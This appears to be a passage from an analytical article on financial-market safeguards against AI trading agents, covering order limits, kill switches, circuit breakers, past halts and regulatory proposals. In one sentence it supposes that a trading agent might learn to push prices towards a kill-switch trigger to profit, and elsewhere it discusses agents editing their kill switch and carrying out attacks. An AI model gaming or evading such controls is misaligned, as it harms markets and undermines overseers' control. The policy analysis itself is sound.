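Order limits act earliest and do not depend on how the agent reasons. A broker that caps each order at $10,000 will block an agent's order to sell $10 million of shares, whether the cause is a lost memory, a malicious instruction or a misplaced decimal.

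The same cap does not limit the combined sales of agents that make the same mistake. If 50,000 customers' agents each sell $5,000 of the same company's shares, every order passes and the sales total $250 million. The broker could add a limit on its customers' combined sales, but it would then have to refuse some customers who had good reasons to sell. Agents at other brokers could still trade.

A firm's kill switch acts after orders have started to go wrong. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one that can cancel all their unfilled orders at once, but it cannot undo trades. If Knight Capital had used such a switch ten minutes into its 2012 failure, it would still have had roughly $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, assuming they built up at a steady rate. The switch also has to work without the agent's help, and the agent should not be able to edit it,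 even if it can edit the surrounding software.

### Pauses for one share or the whole market

US exchanges limit how fast the price of a single share can move. For large companies, trades during most of the day must take place within 5% of the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the quoted price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Exchanges adopted this rule, known as Limit Up-Limit Down, after the Flash Crash of 2010.

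A steady fall can avoid triggering a pause because the average moves with the price. Suppose a share starts at $100 and loses $1 a minute. Its average over the last five minutes is always about $2.50 above the current price, so the price stays inside the band. After 20 minutes the share has lost a fifth of its value without triggering a pause. It would have to fall by roughly 2% a minute to reach the edge of the band. The pause failed to start in Wang and Saxena's simulation for the same reason.

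A market-wide circuit breaker has a fixed starting point, the S&P 500's close on the previous day:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Level if the previous close was 7,000 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 6,090 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 5,600 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

These thresholds would miss most of the episodes that people blame on trading software or AI. On 5 November 2026 the S&P 500 closed down 4.4%, well short of the first threshold. The false tariff headline of April 2025 pushed prices up, and the circuit breaker responds only to falls. An agent failure that caused a few companies' share prices to collapse would barely move an index of 500.

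The Flash Crash would probably have triggered today's rule, because the S&P 500 was briefly down more than 8%. At the time, the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the market did not reach. But the five-second pause in the futures market came earlier and was enough, which suggests that where and how soon a safeguard acts can matter more than how long it lasts.

### What past halts achieved

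The US circuit breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread. On the first three days, prices kept falling after trading restarted, and the S&P 500 closed down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0%. On the fourth, it recovered some of its loss and closed down 5.2%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. Its members run the system they were judging, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts. Still, trading restarted in an orderly way each time.

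China fared much worse with the circuit breaker it introduced in January 2016, which stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Falls in the market triggered both halts on the first day. Three days later, the market reached the first threshold within 15 minutes of opening and the second within about two minutes of restarting. The authorities then suspended the scheme, after four days of trading.

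This probably happened because investors feared being locked in. Once the market had fallen 5%, a further drop of two percentage points would close it, so anyone who might need to sell had a reason to do it at once. Economists call this pull towards the threshold the magnet effect. In the US, the first two thresholds are six points apart and neither closes the market for the day, so investors have much less reason to rush. Chinese shares were already under pressure for other reasons, so the circuit breaker may have sped up a fall that was coming anyway.

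Trading pauses in single shares can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders normally correct a fund's low price by buying the fund and selling the shares it holds. Although each pause followed the rules, together they kept blocking one side of this trade or the other, which drove those buyers away. Some funds fell far below the value of what they owned.

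Halts therefore seem to work best when a shortage of buyers is temporary, or when traders can use the pause to check a false report. In Seoul on 23 June 2026, a 20-minute halt gave traders time to reconsider, but the market fell further afterwards.

### The case for stopping only the AI traders

A market-wide halt is crude because it stops pension funds and bargain hunters along with the traders causing the trouble. If a flaw in one popular model made thousands of agents sell, it would be better to stop those agents and let everyone else buy. A kill switch for a class of AI systems would make this possible, and would also allow authorities to act before the index had fallen 7%.

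To use a kill switch on AI agents, someone would first have to know which orders came from them. Since 2018, EU rules have required trading firms to record which algorithm made a decision, but the record does not show whether an LLM was involved. If a customer connects an agent to a brokerage account, its orders may look like the customer's own. Business Quarter reports that financial institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Using a kill switch would require the same information within seconds.

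Guessing from behaviour which accounts are run by agents would be a poor substitute. Suppose agents run 1% of a broker's million accounts, and a test flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. If the broker blocked every flagged account, it would stop 9,000 agents and 49,500 people, so more than five in six of the blocks would be mistakes.

Even with perfect labels, regulators would have to decide what counts as an AI trader. In FMSB's example, an LLM turns news into a trading signal and ordinary software places the order. If the switch covers such software, it could stop a large part of professional trading. If it doesn't, firms could avoid the switch by putting a simple program between the model and the exchange. A switch for AI traders also can't stop an investor who reads a chatbot's advice and sells by hand.

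Stopping the agents could also leave the market short of buyers. Suppose that in each minute of a falling market, investors want to sell 50,000 shares and others are willing to buy 60,000 near the current price. AI agents account for 20,000 of the sales and 35,000 of the purchases. Stopping them would leave 30,000 shares for sale and buyers for only 25,000, turning a surplus of buyers into a shortage. If the agents had mostly been selling, stopping them would have helped. Regulators would need to know whether the agents were mostly buying or selling before they acted, and they do not have the data.

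The switch could also interrupt a hedge, which is a trade that protects a firm against losses on something it already owns. Suppose a dealer's agent buys $50 million of shares from a pension fund and starts to sell $50 million of futures to offset any fall in the shares. If the switch stops the agent after it has sold $10 million, the dealer is exposed on the other $40 million, and a further 5% fall costs it $2 million. An exemption for hedges would be hard to apply if the exchange cannot see the rest of the firm's positions, because it could not tell a sale that reduces the firm's risk from a bet on falling prices.

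Traders would also prepare for the switch. If everyone knew that it took effect after a 4% fall, an agent with shares to sell would do better to sell after a 3% fall. Authorities could keep the trigger secret, but then firms could not plan for it, and some might withdraw from the market at the first sign of trouble. An agent like Hall's Flo might learn to push prices towards the trigger if it expected to profit from what followed.

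The hardest problem may be timing. An ordinary circuit breaker depends only on price, but to use a switch for "faulty AI models", officials would have to decide whether agents were causing a fall or only responding to bad news. In an emergency, they might have a few minutes to do this. After the 2010 crash, regulators with access to trading records took almost five months to publish their explanation, and researchers continued to dispute it.

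These objections are weaker against a switch that acts closer to the agent. The order freeze that helped prevent crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulation was part of each agent's own software, so nobody had to identify the agents from outside or diagnose the cause. But those agents were small investors, not market makers, so the freeze removed sellers without removing much liquidity. A similar rule for market-making agents could remove much more. Brokers could start with agents in retail accounts, where the case for a freeze is strongest, and still let customers place orders themselves.

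### When one bank stands in for another

These trading controls don't help if an agent's attack shuts down a bank's payment systems. Breeden asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. She gave the example of Ukraine's Power Banking programme, which began in 2022, when Russian attacks were causing long power cuts. She also asked whether the most important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main systems on empty machines.

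In July the Bank of England described one version of this as a "stand-in facility" that would provide a minimum level of service. If a fund's own bank could not send a margin payment, for example, the stand-in could send it, and the fund's broker would not need to sell the fund's holdings. This could prevent some forced sales, but it would not help a fund that has run out of money.

The stand-in bank needs a recent and correct copy of the customer's balance. If an intruder changed the records before the failure, the copy may contain the same error. The banks also have to agree beforehand who bears the loss if the stand-in pays out money the customer did not have. Banks can rehearse how to handle these practical problems, which makes this proposal more mature than a kill switch for AI traders, though it is expensive.

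### Whether the existing rules are enough

Some of the best arguments against new rules come from the Bank itself. In 2024 Hall doubted that regulators needed to require trading agents to learn regulatory rule books, because managers were already answerable for what their algorithms did. He argued that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for whatever the extra complexity causes. That responsibility gives firms a reason to be careful without requiring a legal definition of an AI agent.

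Many firms seem content with this approach. Breeden told the Treasury Committee that when the Bank and the FCA asked in 2022 how their rules should apply to AI, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to using it safely. But rules that don't hinder adoption may still fail to prevent a crash, and firms have more reason to complain about rules that are too strict than about ones that are too loose.

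The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators around the world, has so far concentrated on individual firms too. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, chairs it. In June 2026 it began a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. There are 12 practices, according to Business Quarter, and they cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. A firm that followed them would be more likely to catch a faulty agent before it traded, and to know whom to contact if a faulty agent did trade.

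Synchronized selling could happen even if every firm followed good practice. If 100 firms each test an agent and correctly find that it sells sensibly after bad news, the agents may still all sell in the same minute. The Bank of England's November assessment warns that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each works as intended. In July, the Bank asked whether regulators have the "visibility, indicators, and intervention mechanisms" to contain such collective behaviour. On the evidence so far, regulators lack the visibility that the indicators and intervention mechanisms depend on.

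The International Monetary Fund has gone further than the FSB on trading halts. Its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 advised authorities and exchanges to consider whether AI-driven trading called for new or different circuit breakers and margin rules. Nikhil Rathi, who runs the FCA, says in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that AI is developing faster than traditional regulation and that the FCA is putting more emphasis on risks to the whole system.

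Another largely untested power allows the UK Treasury to designate a technology company as a critical third party, which lets financial regulators oversee the services it provides to banks and markets. The MPs wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. By April it had designated none, and officials were still gathering evidence. Designation would not stop an agent from placing a bad order, but if thousands of trading agents shared a model, it could let regulators question the model's supplier before the model failed.
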